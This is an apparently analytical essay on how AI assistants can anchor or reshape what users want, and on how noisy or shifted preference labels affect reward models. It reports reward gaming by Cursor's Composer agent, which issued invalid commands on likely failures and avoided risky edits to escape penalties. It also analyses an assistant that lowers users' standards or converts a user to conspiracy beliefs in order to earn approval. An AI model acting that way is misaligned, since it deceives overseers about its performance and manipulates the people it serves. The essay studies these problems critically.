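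Researchers have modelled this kind of influence for years. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models how a person's opinions and a recommender system affect each other. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), every recommended item shifts the person's preferences, but later items shift them less. A pull that weakened similarly, from 20% in the first month to 10% in the second and 6.7% in the third, would leave Jonas at about 8.6 minutes, with most of the shift coming from the early drafts. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds retraining on what users choose, and defines equilibrium as a state in which neither the model nor its users change any more. An assistant can have this kind of influence without planning to, and Jonas's has no such plan.

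Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in one step and in total. For Jonas those amounts are 1.2 and 1.64 minutes, but an assistant could enforce such limits only if it knew what he had wanted before.

A change in what someone wants isn't always a mistake. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model with a user's past feedback, cautions that later feedback may introduce a new requirement rather than refine an old preference. Jonas may have chosen 10 minutes out of habit. If his colleagues stop listening after eight minutes, the short first draft moved him closer to a length he would endorse on reflection, and a 16-minute draft would have moved him further away.

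## How to tell discovery from anchoring

Jonas's edits would have looked the same if he had wanted a shorter talk all along. To find out whether what someone wants has changed, researchers need evidence beyond the edits, and the kind of evidence depends on what might have changed.

Suppose Ines rates an itinerary 6 out of 10 in March and 7 in April. The extra point may be *random error*, perhaps because she was tired in March. Her *standard* may have changed, so that after a month of bad itineraries she rates every itinerary a point higher but ranks them in the same order. Or her *values* may have changed. If she now cares more about arriving rested than about saving money, her ranking will change too.

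Discovery can happen without a change in values. Ines wanted to reach her meeting on time both before and after she saw the tight connection in Frankfurt, and she learned that this took a longer connection. Anchoring can also leave her values unchanged and change only a number.

Health researchers use the term "response shift" for changes in how people judge their own condition. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they told interviewers that the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that participants had become stricter about what counted as dogmatic. They proposed asking people at the end to rate how dogmatic they had been at the start, so that both ratings would use the same standard. This method relies on memory, but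 someone studying an AI assistant can show people the old draft again.

### What each design can separate

The most direct test for anchoring is to vary the first output at random. If people who first see a €190 hotel set higher price limits than people who first see a €110 one, the hotel caused the difference. But people may also have learned something about the market from a real price. To separate this learning from anchoring, researchers would have to eventually show everyone the same prices and see whether the gap closes. The test also measures only an average difference, so it can't identify which people the price influenced, and it would miss a requirement that people thought of equally often after seeing either hotel.

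In an *unassisted comparison*, some people write their specification without seeing any output. The difference between their specifications and those of the assistant's users shows the total effect of seeing outputs, but doesn't separate discovery from anchoring. The unassisted group needs as much time to think as the assistant's users, or ideas that people would have had anyway will be attributed to the assistant. The amount of editing can also be too coarse a measure. Röttger and colleagues planned to analyse how much writers changed the AI's paragraphs, but the edits were so rare and small that they analysed only whether writers made any.

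A *control item*, an unchanged item that the same person judges again later, can reveal a changed standard. One item isn't enough to distinguish a changed standard from random error, but several might be. If Ines rates ten old itineraries higher by about the same amount, her standard has probably changed, but if she ranks them in a different order, her values may have changed. Researchers would first need to know how much her ratings vary when she rates the same itineraries twice in one sitting.

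A *delayed retest* shows whether a change lasts once people can no longer see the output. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a choice blindness experiment with faces in Singapore. Two weeks later, the swaps made no difference to how attractive people found the faces, which suggests that any shift had worn off. But a retest alone can't separate discovery from anchoring, because a discovery can fade (Ines could forget about connections until she next misses a flight) and anchoring to an arbitrary price can last.

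Having people choose after reviewing all the options, as in the housing study, shows which specification served them best, provided that the list doesn't mark what the assistant recommended. If it does, people may defend what they already have.

Random error can bias all of these comparisons if researchers group people by what they chose, as in the older studies that Chen and Risen criticised. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) pooled four studies that avoided this problem and found that choosing had an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large, incentivised experiment on risky decisions that found no effect. To learn whether casual drafts change people's taste, a developer should therefore compare users randomly given casual drafts with users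 who were not, rather than study users who switched to them.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Lingyu Zhang, Mitchell Wang and Boyuan Chen asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas, then a second set of seven a median of 23 days later. A language model had generated six ideas in each set. The seventh, a control, came from a published paper close to the researcher's field and appeared both times, in the same format as the others. Participants didn't know that one idea would return. They scored each idea from 0 to 10 overall and rated eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

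The two marks for the control idea agreed only moderately. Their intraclass correlation was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone had repeated their first mark exactly. One person's mark had to move by about 4.4 points before the team could be confident that the change wasn't random error, so a researcher who went from 5 to 8 may not have changed their mind.

On average, the control idea gained 0.44 points, but the change wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12, 95% confidence interval -0.12 to 1.01). The team also estimated how much each quality counted towards the overall mark and found no significant change. They conclude that the scientists' standards drifted while their priorities stayed the same. The evidence that standards drifted is weak. Stable priorities are plausible, though a study this size could miss a modest change.

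This matters for the paper's main result about AI. After the first wave, the team fitted an AI evaluator to the scientists' ratings and used it to pick the second set of ideas from the same pool. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but after the team subtracted each person's change on the control idea, the difference was −0.16.

The correction subtracted an average shift whose true value may have been zero. The corrected result is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45 that still includes the original gain. The study is therefore a good reason to use control items, but it can't show whether the AI picked better ideas or the scientists became more generous.

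Some of the paper's other figures suggest less drift. On average, 2.8 of the six AI ideas appeared in both sets, so they served as accidental controls. The second set scored 0.57 points higher than the first among ideas that appeared in only one set, and 0.29 points higher across all the AI ideas. This implies that scores for the repeated ideas hardly changed, though they should have risen too if people had become more generous overall. The calculation is rough because the overlap varied from person to person. Another 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas twice, and their ratings rose by only 0.13, which could also be chance.

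### Who should get the kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated more items in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled layouts that made them harder to recognise.

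On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes weren't just random noise. But random error would produce much the same pattern, because small errors in judgment are much more likely to change a close decision than a clear one.

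They looked for changed values by estimating the weight of each feature in a person's answers in each session. The estimates agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. In the largest group, 153 people, both the answers and the estimated weights were relatively unstable. Random error can look like changed values here too, because inconsistent answers to 60 questions give poor estimates of eight weights, and those estimates would vary between sessions even if the person's values stayed the same.

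When the researchers trained a model on one session's answers from someone in this unstable group, its predictions tended to get worse over time. The trend was significant for three of the four sessions they tested. Steady random error should have made the model about equally wrong throughout, so at least some of these people probably changed how they decided.

That still doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. People with more consistent answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or got tired of reading about eight features. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change but perhaps not the second, and that it can't distinguish them from choices alone.

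### Seeing one's old words again

Over longer periods, people's general wishes can look stable. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people in 2023 wrote short descriptions of how they wanted AI to behave and rated responses from language models. About 22 months later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 of them for *PRISM-X* (2026). The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Yet when the researchers showed people their old descriptions, 92% agreed that they still reflected their preferences.

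This doesn't contradict the kidney study. A person can want honest, concise answers for years and still judge a particular answer differently from one day to the next. Even in one sitting, participants gave their top ranking to the model they rated highest only 69% of the time.

But the 92% may overstate how stable the wishes were. People reread their text before saying whether they still agreed with it, so the text may have anchored them. It is also easy to agree with a general statement one wrote oneself. About 248 people (46.8% of participants) then edited the text, though only 42 had not agreed that it still represented them. So more than 200 people endorsed their description and changed it anyway. The edits averaged 121 characters, which Kirk and colleagues describe as small, but that is about a sentence, and participants had been asked to write only two to five.

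In a better test, half the participants would write a new description before seeing their old one. Researchers would have to compare the requirements in the two texts, since nobody would reproduce their old wording exactly. If people who wrote afresh listed many different requirements and people who saw their old text kept most of theirs, the 92% would mean much less. Some of those differences would be random error, because people forget to mention things they care about. A third group could write two descriptions a day apart so that researchers could estimate how many.

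### When people choose against their stated priorities

What people say they want can differ from what they choose even when nothing has changed. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of invented work emails and asked which they would rather have AI help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Participants later ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their 750 choices mostly followed effort and had no overall relationship with urgency.

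Predictions based on people's stated priorities were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their choices. Lai and colleagues call the mismatch between stated priorities and choices a complete inversion, which seems too strong because urgency barely beat effort in the stated rankings, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. Participants may also have been right that urgency mattered and wrong only about how it affected their choices. They tended to want help with urgent routine emails but not with urgent unfamiliar ones, although this pattern wasn't statistically significant.

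Still, the question itself seems to have affected their answers. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave for individual choices, but in 66% of their later accounts of how they had decided.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that the size of such a gap can depend on how researchers measure it. They used the original PRISM data, in which 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities before judging 29,347 responses. People who gave a quality high priority didn't reliably favour responses that scored well on a simple text measure of it, such as a count of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". But they did favour responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. With only the text measures, a researcher might have concluded that people didn't know their own values.

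Participants generally rated longer responses higher, but this tendency was weaker among those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length. So a correction such as "too long" can provide information about later judgments that a list of general priorities doesn't.

Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate how much each person cared about features such as length. People differed in lasting ways, but estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. Most people had only about six conversations, which was too few to estimate this precisely. A developer who compared a user's estimates from January and June could easily mistake this imprecision for a change in the user's values.

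The developer could make a similar mistake by comparing a rule that Ines wrote in March with the hotels she chose in April. The rule and the choices might conflict even if she had made both on the same day. To detect change, researchers have to compare rules written at different times, or choices made at different times.

### An experiment for a corrected assistant

One experiment could combine the five designs. Participants would plan a trip like Ines's, and one in twenty would receive the trip they choose at the end, so that their answers matter.

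Everyone first writes an instruction for the assistant. They then rate eight control itineraries for a different city, do an unrelated task and rate the same eight again in another order. The differences between the two sets of ratings measure random error. The control itineraries have direct flights and hidden prices, so they can't suggest a price or make anyone think of connections. They vary in landing time and distance from the meeting, so the ratings can still reflect what people value.

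The researchers then randomly assign participants to five groups. Four groups correct the assistant until they are satisfied. Each of these groups starts with a different combination of hotel price (€110 or €190) and connection time (35 minutes or two hours) in its first itinerary. After that, the assistant searches in the same way for all four groups. It never finds a hotel within walking distance of the meeting, although several exist at ordinary prices. The fifth group spends the same amount of time improving its instruction without seeing any itineraries for the trip.

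Everyone rates the control itineraries again at the end of the session and again three weeks later. At the three-week session, they also write a new instruction for the same trip without seeing their old one. Then they read a full list of 60 itineraries and choose one.

The researchers record each person's price limit, any minimum connection time and whether the person still asks for a hotel within walking distance. They also check which of the three instructions (original, corrected or rewritten) would have ranked the final choice highest.

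| Explanation | End of first session | Three weeks later | After the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Control ratings vary no more than they did between the first two ratings | No consistent direction | Choices don't depend on the first itinerary |
| Changed standard | People who corrected the assistant rate all the control itineraries higher, or all lower | The shift remains if the new standard lasts | Little effect, since the order of the options is the same |
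| Changed values | Control itineraries change places | The new order remains | Choices follow the new order |
| Anchoring | Price limits are higher after the €190 hotel | The gap shrinks if the pull was brief | People who started at €190 still choose dearer hotels, unless the list corrects them |
| Discovery | More people ask for a longer connection after seeing 35 minutes | They ask for it again | All groups avoid tight connections |
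| Accommodation | People who corrected the assistant stop asking for walking distance, and the fifth group doesn't | The request may return | People choose hotels within walking distance after all |

The full list distinguishes discovery from anchoring most clearly. If people have good reason to avoid tight connections, those who never saw one while using the assistant should also avoid them in the list, so the groups should end up agreeing. If the €190 hotel only changed what people thought of as a normal price, the groups may still disagree after seeing the same 60 prices. If they agree by then, the first price may have misled people only until they knew the market, in which case the limits in the assistant's records would still be wrong.

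Replacing the two-hour connection with a 50-minute one would test whether people can discover a requirement and still be anchored on its number. If they can, both groups should ask for a longer connection but give different numbers of minutes.

The experiment would need about 175 people for each starting price to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, which is less than half the gap in the sitcom experiment. Many more would have to start, since only 404 of the kidney study's 1,410 participants passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

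No published study appears to have run this combination, though several have run parts of it. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned slanted writing assistants and included people who wrote alone, but measured opinions in the same session. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment that varied whether an AI summary of product reviews was positive and whether people saw it before the reviews. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested whether a summary's position on the page mattered. In the last two studies, people read the AI's text but didn't correct it.

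*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) covers a longer period, 28 days, during which people had AI conversations on personal, non-personal or open-ended topics that the researchers assigned. Before and after, people said whether they would rather discuss personal matters with an AI or a human. Adjusted for initial preference, the odds of preferring AI afterward were about three times as high for people assigned personal topics as for those assigned non-personal topics. The people assigned personal topics may have discovered that AI was useful for such conversations or just got used to it, and asking for the same preference before and after can't show which.

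## What happens when changing preferences become training data

If Ines's choice of the €165 hotel over the €185 one becomes a training example, the stored comparison leaves out her €120 limit, the airport hotels that made €165 look cheap, and the central hotels the assistant never found. Fitting one reward model to thousands of people's choices loses even more of what each choice meant.

Say that 75% of customers who compare a hotel near a tram stop with one by the airport pick the tram. The score gap that fits this is

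$$r(\text{tram}) - r(\text{airport}) = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.1$$

Three different sets of preferences could each produce the gap of 1.1. Every customer may lean slightly towards the tram and pick it three times out of four. Three quarters of them may firmly want the tram and the rest firmly want the airport, in which case the assistant should ask each customer. Or half may want the tram while the other half have no opinion and click at random. In all three cases, training will push the assistant towards tram hotels for everybody.

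### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have put great effort into combining people's labels and very little into checking that the labels express preferences. They sort labels into four kinds. A *genuine preference* holds up over time and across different wordings. A *constructed preference* carries some information, but depends on what the person had in mind when answering. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view and answers because the task requires it. The term comes from 1960s public opinion research, which found that many people gave practically random answers when asked the same political question months apart. A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself, for instance when people misread the instructions.

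They recommend training on genuine preferences, interpreting constructed ones cautiously, giving non-attitudes little or no weight, and fixing any task that produces artifacts. To tell these kinds of answers apart, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare a person's answers to different items about the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were from 0 to 100, the figure was 36% of 673 pairs. However, in more than half of those differing pairs, the researchers thought one request was worse, so the scores should have differed. Where the two requests meant the same thing, scores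 differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

They then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had scored exactly the same exchange differently.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
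| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these disagreements, but this figure doesn't measure their share of all labels. The researchers also based the classification on content, reserving "non-attitude" for material that gives no plausible basis for a preference, so greetings ended up there almost by definition.

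Consistency is also an imperfect guide to which labels to keep. If Ines gives a 35-minute connection 80 points in March and 20 in April, after missing a flight, she has made a discovery, but a filter for inconsistency might discard her judgment. The people who priced the unpleasant noise would probably pass such a filter, because their prices were orderly even though the starting number was arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that two people can each be perfectly consistent even if one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other always takes it to mean "comforting".

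Filtering out inconsistent annotators can change the results a lot. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. PluriHarms concludes that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive. The scale may account for part of this, since someone who rates almost everything between 95 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter would then favour people who use the top of the scale, whether or not they judge better. Whether filtering produces a better reward model is still an open question.

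### Annotators who defended the wrong response

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if someone switched their choices, as in the choice blindness experiments with faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked why. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Thirty-nine people objected to none.

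People probably adopted the other response less than 91% of the time. In 69 cases their explanation matched the response they had chosen, so they were probably writing from memory. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match either response ("Good response. I like it"). People clearly defended the swapped response in only 42 cases. One person had picked an answer linking the name Lucifer to Venus, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. Some people also noticed the swaps without objecting. Nine let all four of their swaps pass but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

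The participants were judging strangers' conversations and didn't need either response. Ines would be much more likely to notice if the assistant booked the hotel she had just turned down. The swap also came after the click, so the experiment didn't create any false labels. But it suggests that annotators may hold many of these preferences loosely. Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, which suggests the same.

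### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu simulated false labels to find out what they would do to a reward model. He took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, reversed a random share of them, and trained two small reward models on the result. Accuracy is how often a model gives the higher score to the response that annotators chose, measured on pairs held back from training. Signal strength is the average gap between the two scores.

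A short calculation shows why these can come apart. If 90% of people prefer response A and software reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the share of labels favouring A becomes

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon) + 0.1\,\varepsilon = 0.9 - 0.8\,\varepsilon$$

| Labels reversed | Labels favouring A | Score gap that fits them | Fall in accuracy of Wu's smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | – |
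| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

The gap in this example halves when about 19% of labels are false. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, and A keeps the higher score until half the labels are false. In Wu's experiment, the gap halved at 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little wrong at either point.

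A smaller gap between scores needn't do harm by itself, because the developer can double every score without changing the ranking. The harm comes from ranking responses of similar quality in the wrong order. Wu had each version of the reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a request, then scored the picks with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of false labels grew, and at 50% picking was no better than choosing at random. Yet the scores each reward model gave its own picks rose with the number of responses, because the highest of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of two even if the scores are meaningless. This happened even with the model trained on 50% false labels, which had learned to give longer responses higher scores.

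Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Wu suspects that swaps are most likely to go unnoticed on close pairs. His evidence is that language models acting as judges more often accepted a false report of their choice when their original preference was weak. Using these models as judges doesn't avoid the problem. Most of the 15 he tested corrected a calm false report, but when the experimenter told them to reconsider a choice, they typically gave in about 91% of the time.

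Random reversals are also a poor model of accommodation, which goes in one direction. Suppose 60% of customers would prefer a central hotel to one by the airport. If software reverses 30% of their labels at random, 54% of the labels still favour the central hotel. But if a third of the people who wanted the central hotel settle for the airport one, and nobody moves the other way, only 40% of the labels favour the central hotel. The reward model then ranks the airport hotel higher. Collecting more labels from customers of the same assistant would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

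### Changing how people judge

Another approach is to change people's judgments to suit the training method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then watched pairs of short clips and chose between the paths shown.

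A clip can end before the vehicle arrives, so there are two sensible ways to judge it. One path might collect a coin while heading the wrong way, and another might go straight towards the destination and collect nothing. The path with the coin has the higher *partial return*, meaning more points within the clip. The direct path has lower *regret*, meaning its moves are closer to the best ones available. Most training methods assume that people judge by partial return, but participants left to themselves were closer to judging by regret.

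When the researchers displayed either number beside the clips or taught people to calculate it, people's choices moved towards it. Changing only the question was less reliable. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the basic game. In a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, a question designed to promote a third standard moved people towards regret instead. Except in the experiment that displayed the numbers, each group had only nine or ten people. Training on the influenced choices usually produced a better reward function, but it produced a worse one when people had been taught partial return.

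Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they influence how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That claim is reasonable for a game in which everyone has learned the same point values, but Ines has no such values for her trips. If a form keeps asking her which itinerary has the better immediate outcome, she may start to plan her trips around immediate outcomes.

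People's preferences also depend on how capable they think the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and a car that drives poorly may fall off the cliff if it is trained on that preference.

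One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car behaving well, another watched a video of it crashing, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

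In a simulation, the researchers calculated how much worse the results were when beliefs about an agent were wrong. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and in some versions it moved at random half the time.

| Average score after training | Agent never moves at random | Agent moves at random half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Labels assume it never does | 7.92 | −8.45 |
| Labels assume it does half the time | 3.47 | −7.36 |

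They also prove a limit on the loss in a simplified case. If a labeler misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, and a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much as one now, the trained agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the best it could have learned. With $\gamma = 0.9$, misjudging an action by 2 points can lead to a loss of up to 20 points.

A label also leaves out such beliefs. Ines might ask for a two-hour connection because the assistant once failed to rebook her after a delay. A later version may rebook her within seconds, but the training data would still record a preference for long waits.

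Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labelers about an agent's known limits and showing them its recent behavior. This influence is easy to defend because the information is true and helps people give the judgment they mean to give. But if the agent is a car that hardly ever crashes, showing labelers a crash would mislead them.

It also matters whose standard the labels should meet. Amazon can train its editors to write *entar* because the translations are Amazon's. A developer can likewise pay annotators to apply a rule, as long as it doesn't describe the results as what people prefer. But when Ines corrects her own assistant, it is working for her, and the developer has no such claim on her standards. One reasonable test is whether she would agree to the influence if she knew about it and why it was there. She would probably agree to being asked about her reasons before she sees any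 hotels, but not to being shown a page of overpriced hotels meant to make €165 look cheap. The developer would have to ask her beforehand, because an influence that works may also change whether she approves of it.

### Two ways to get fewer corrections

An assistant can lower people's standards without anyone planning it. Suppose the developer rewards Ines's assistant for needing few corrections. If it searches widely, she corrects something on one trip in five. If it checks a single site and offers airport hotels, she makes two corrections on the first trip and one on the second, then gets used to airport hotels and stops. After 12 trips, the wide search has led to about 2.4 corrections and the narrow one to 3. After 24 trips, the figures are 4.8 and 3. The reward now favors the narrow search, because Ines makes fewer corrections whether the assistant's work improves or she asks for less.

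Companies already train assistants on how users respond to them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model in the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

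$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that is a relative increase, people accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had to reject far fewer. That looks like better work, though people can also accept code that they wouldn't have chosen to write.

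Cursor used a similar method for Composer, an agent that makes larger edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a version retrained on users' responses as often as every five hours. Compared with the existing version, a retrained version had a 2.28% higher share of edits that stayed in users' code and 3.13% fewer follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction.

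Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The training process had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A log that counted only bad edits would have shown this as an improvement. The team noticed the problem and changed the reward; otherwise, edits would have become much rarer.

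Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done will object, and each objection serves as a bug report. This argument is persuasive for broken commands but much less so for accommodation, because someone who has lowered their standards has nothing to report. Their account doesn't show that Composer lowered anyone's standards, but its two measures of satisfaction could improve whether or not it did.

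### Whose preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed function $R(s,a,s')$ scores what happens when action $a$ turns situation $s$ into $s'$. They add $\theta$, the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the situation and the person:

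$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The score $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ depends on the person's current preferences, $\theta$, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. Someone has to decide which of those scores the assistant should maximise.

In their example, an assistant can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which scores 0. Bob now would score the theories −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who scores them +100. If the assistant adds up Bob's scores as he would give them at each step, showing him theories for $H$ steps earns

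$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

which is positive from the third step on. This is the same trade as in the hotel example, with a cost at the start and an easily satisfied person afterwards. Other rules give other results.

| Whose scores count | What the assistant does to Bob | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | It can pay to make him easier to please |
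| Bob at the end | Converts him even if it plans one step ahead | Any influence is fine if he ends up approving |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | If he starts as a believer, it keeps him one |
| Bob as he would have become without the assistant | Leaves him alone | It gives up on helping him do better than that |
| Bob on reflection | Depends on what that Bob wants | Somebody has to decide who that Bob is |
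| Every possible Bob | Leaves him alone | Often the assistant may do nothing at all |

The assistant hasn't yet had a chance to tamper with a person's earlier preferences, but those preferences exclude everything the person learns later, including Ines's need for a longer connection. Relying on them also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will leave the person unchanged. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

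People often judge better with experience, which is a reason to evaluate an assistant by their later preferences. The drawback is that the assistant can earn approval by changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training on human feedback comes close to using later preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

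Preferences on reflection avoid both problems in principle, but nobody can observe them. A developer who claims to know what Ines would want after ideal reflection may be substituting the company's judgment for hers.

Carroll and colleagues proposed the strictest rule in the table, which allows an action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no assistant. They admit that in many situations the rule would allow the assistant only to do nothing.

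The scores can't show whether the change in Bob is welcome, because a welcome change could produce the same scores. Suppose the assistant gets Bob to do physiotherapy exercises. He hates the first session, scores it −100, and is glad of every one after that. The arithmetic is identical, but most people would call this help. Adding the scores also assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale. If the believer's +100 should count as only +10, converting him wouldn't produce a net gain until the twelfth step.

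Making the assistant plan less far ahead prevents only some kinds of influence. A short horizon rules out slow persuasion, but misleading headlines get clicks at once and lose readers' trust later, so a system with a longer horizon would have more incentive to avoid them. But a longer horizon can also favour influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the system's objective is the sum of its scores at each moment, then over a long enough period it will favour changing the person whenever the average score afterwards is higher. This may matter more as agents take on longer jobs. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues expected users to return only every few hours to judge a finished result, and were adapting their training to that.

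### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran agree that a rule that nearly always recommends doing nothing is of little use. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately change what people want. Under their proposal, Constructive Alignment, a system would pursue a person's well-being over the whole course of their interactions, within limits on how it may change the person. They also distinguish what the assistant does from how its designers have it present the options, since either can change what people want.

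They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. One of their limits, *inner coherence*, restricts how much the layers may conflict:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, D(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D$ measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do in situation $s_t$, $\gamma$ sets how much later conflict counts, and $\varepsilon$ is how much conflict the designers will tolerate. Another constraint, *reflective endorsement*, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back on everything that happened.

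But the person looks back with the preferences they have at the end, so this limit has the same weakness as counting only later preferences. Jonas would pass easily because he sincerely thinks 8.36 minutes is the right length for his talk, even though the assistant's short drafts led him to think so. Inner coherence has a similar loophole, because an assistant can end a conflict between two wishes by getting the person to drop one. If Ines stops caring about the walk to her meeting, it no longer competes with her budget. The separate limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences could catch both cases if the system could compare Jonas's and Ines's current preferences with their original ones. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a system can only infer people's preferences and well-being indirectly, and they call their formal model a sketch.

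Someone also has to choose $\varepsilon$. If the company that sells the assistant chooses it, that company decides how much the assistant may change Ines, and it benefits when she becomes easier to satisfy.

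## Ways of collecting and storing corrections

A limit on how much an assistant may change what Ines wants only works if the assistant knows what she wanted at first. It can get better evidence of that by asking her at the right moment and keeping more of what she says. Most ways of doing this take some of her time.

### Questions before the first draft

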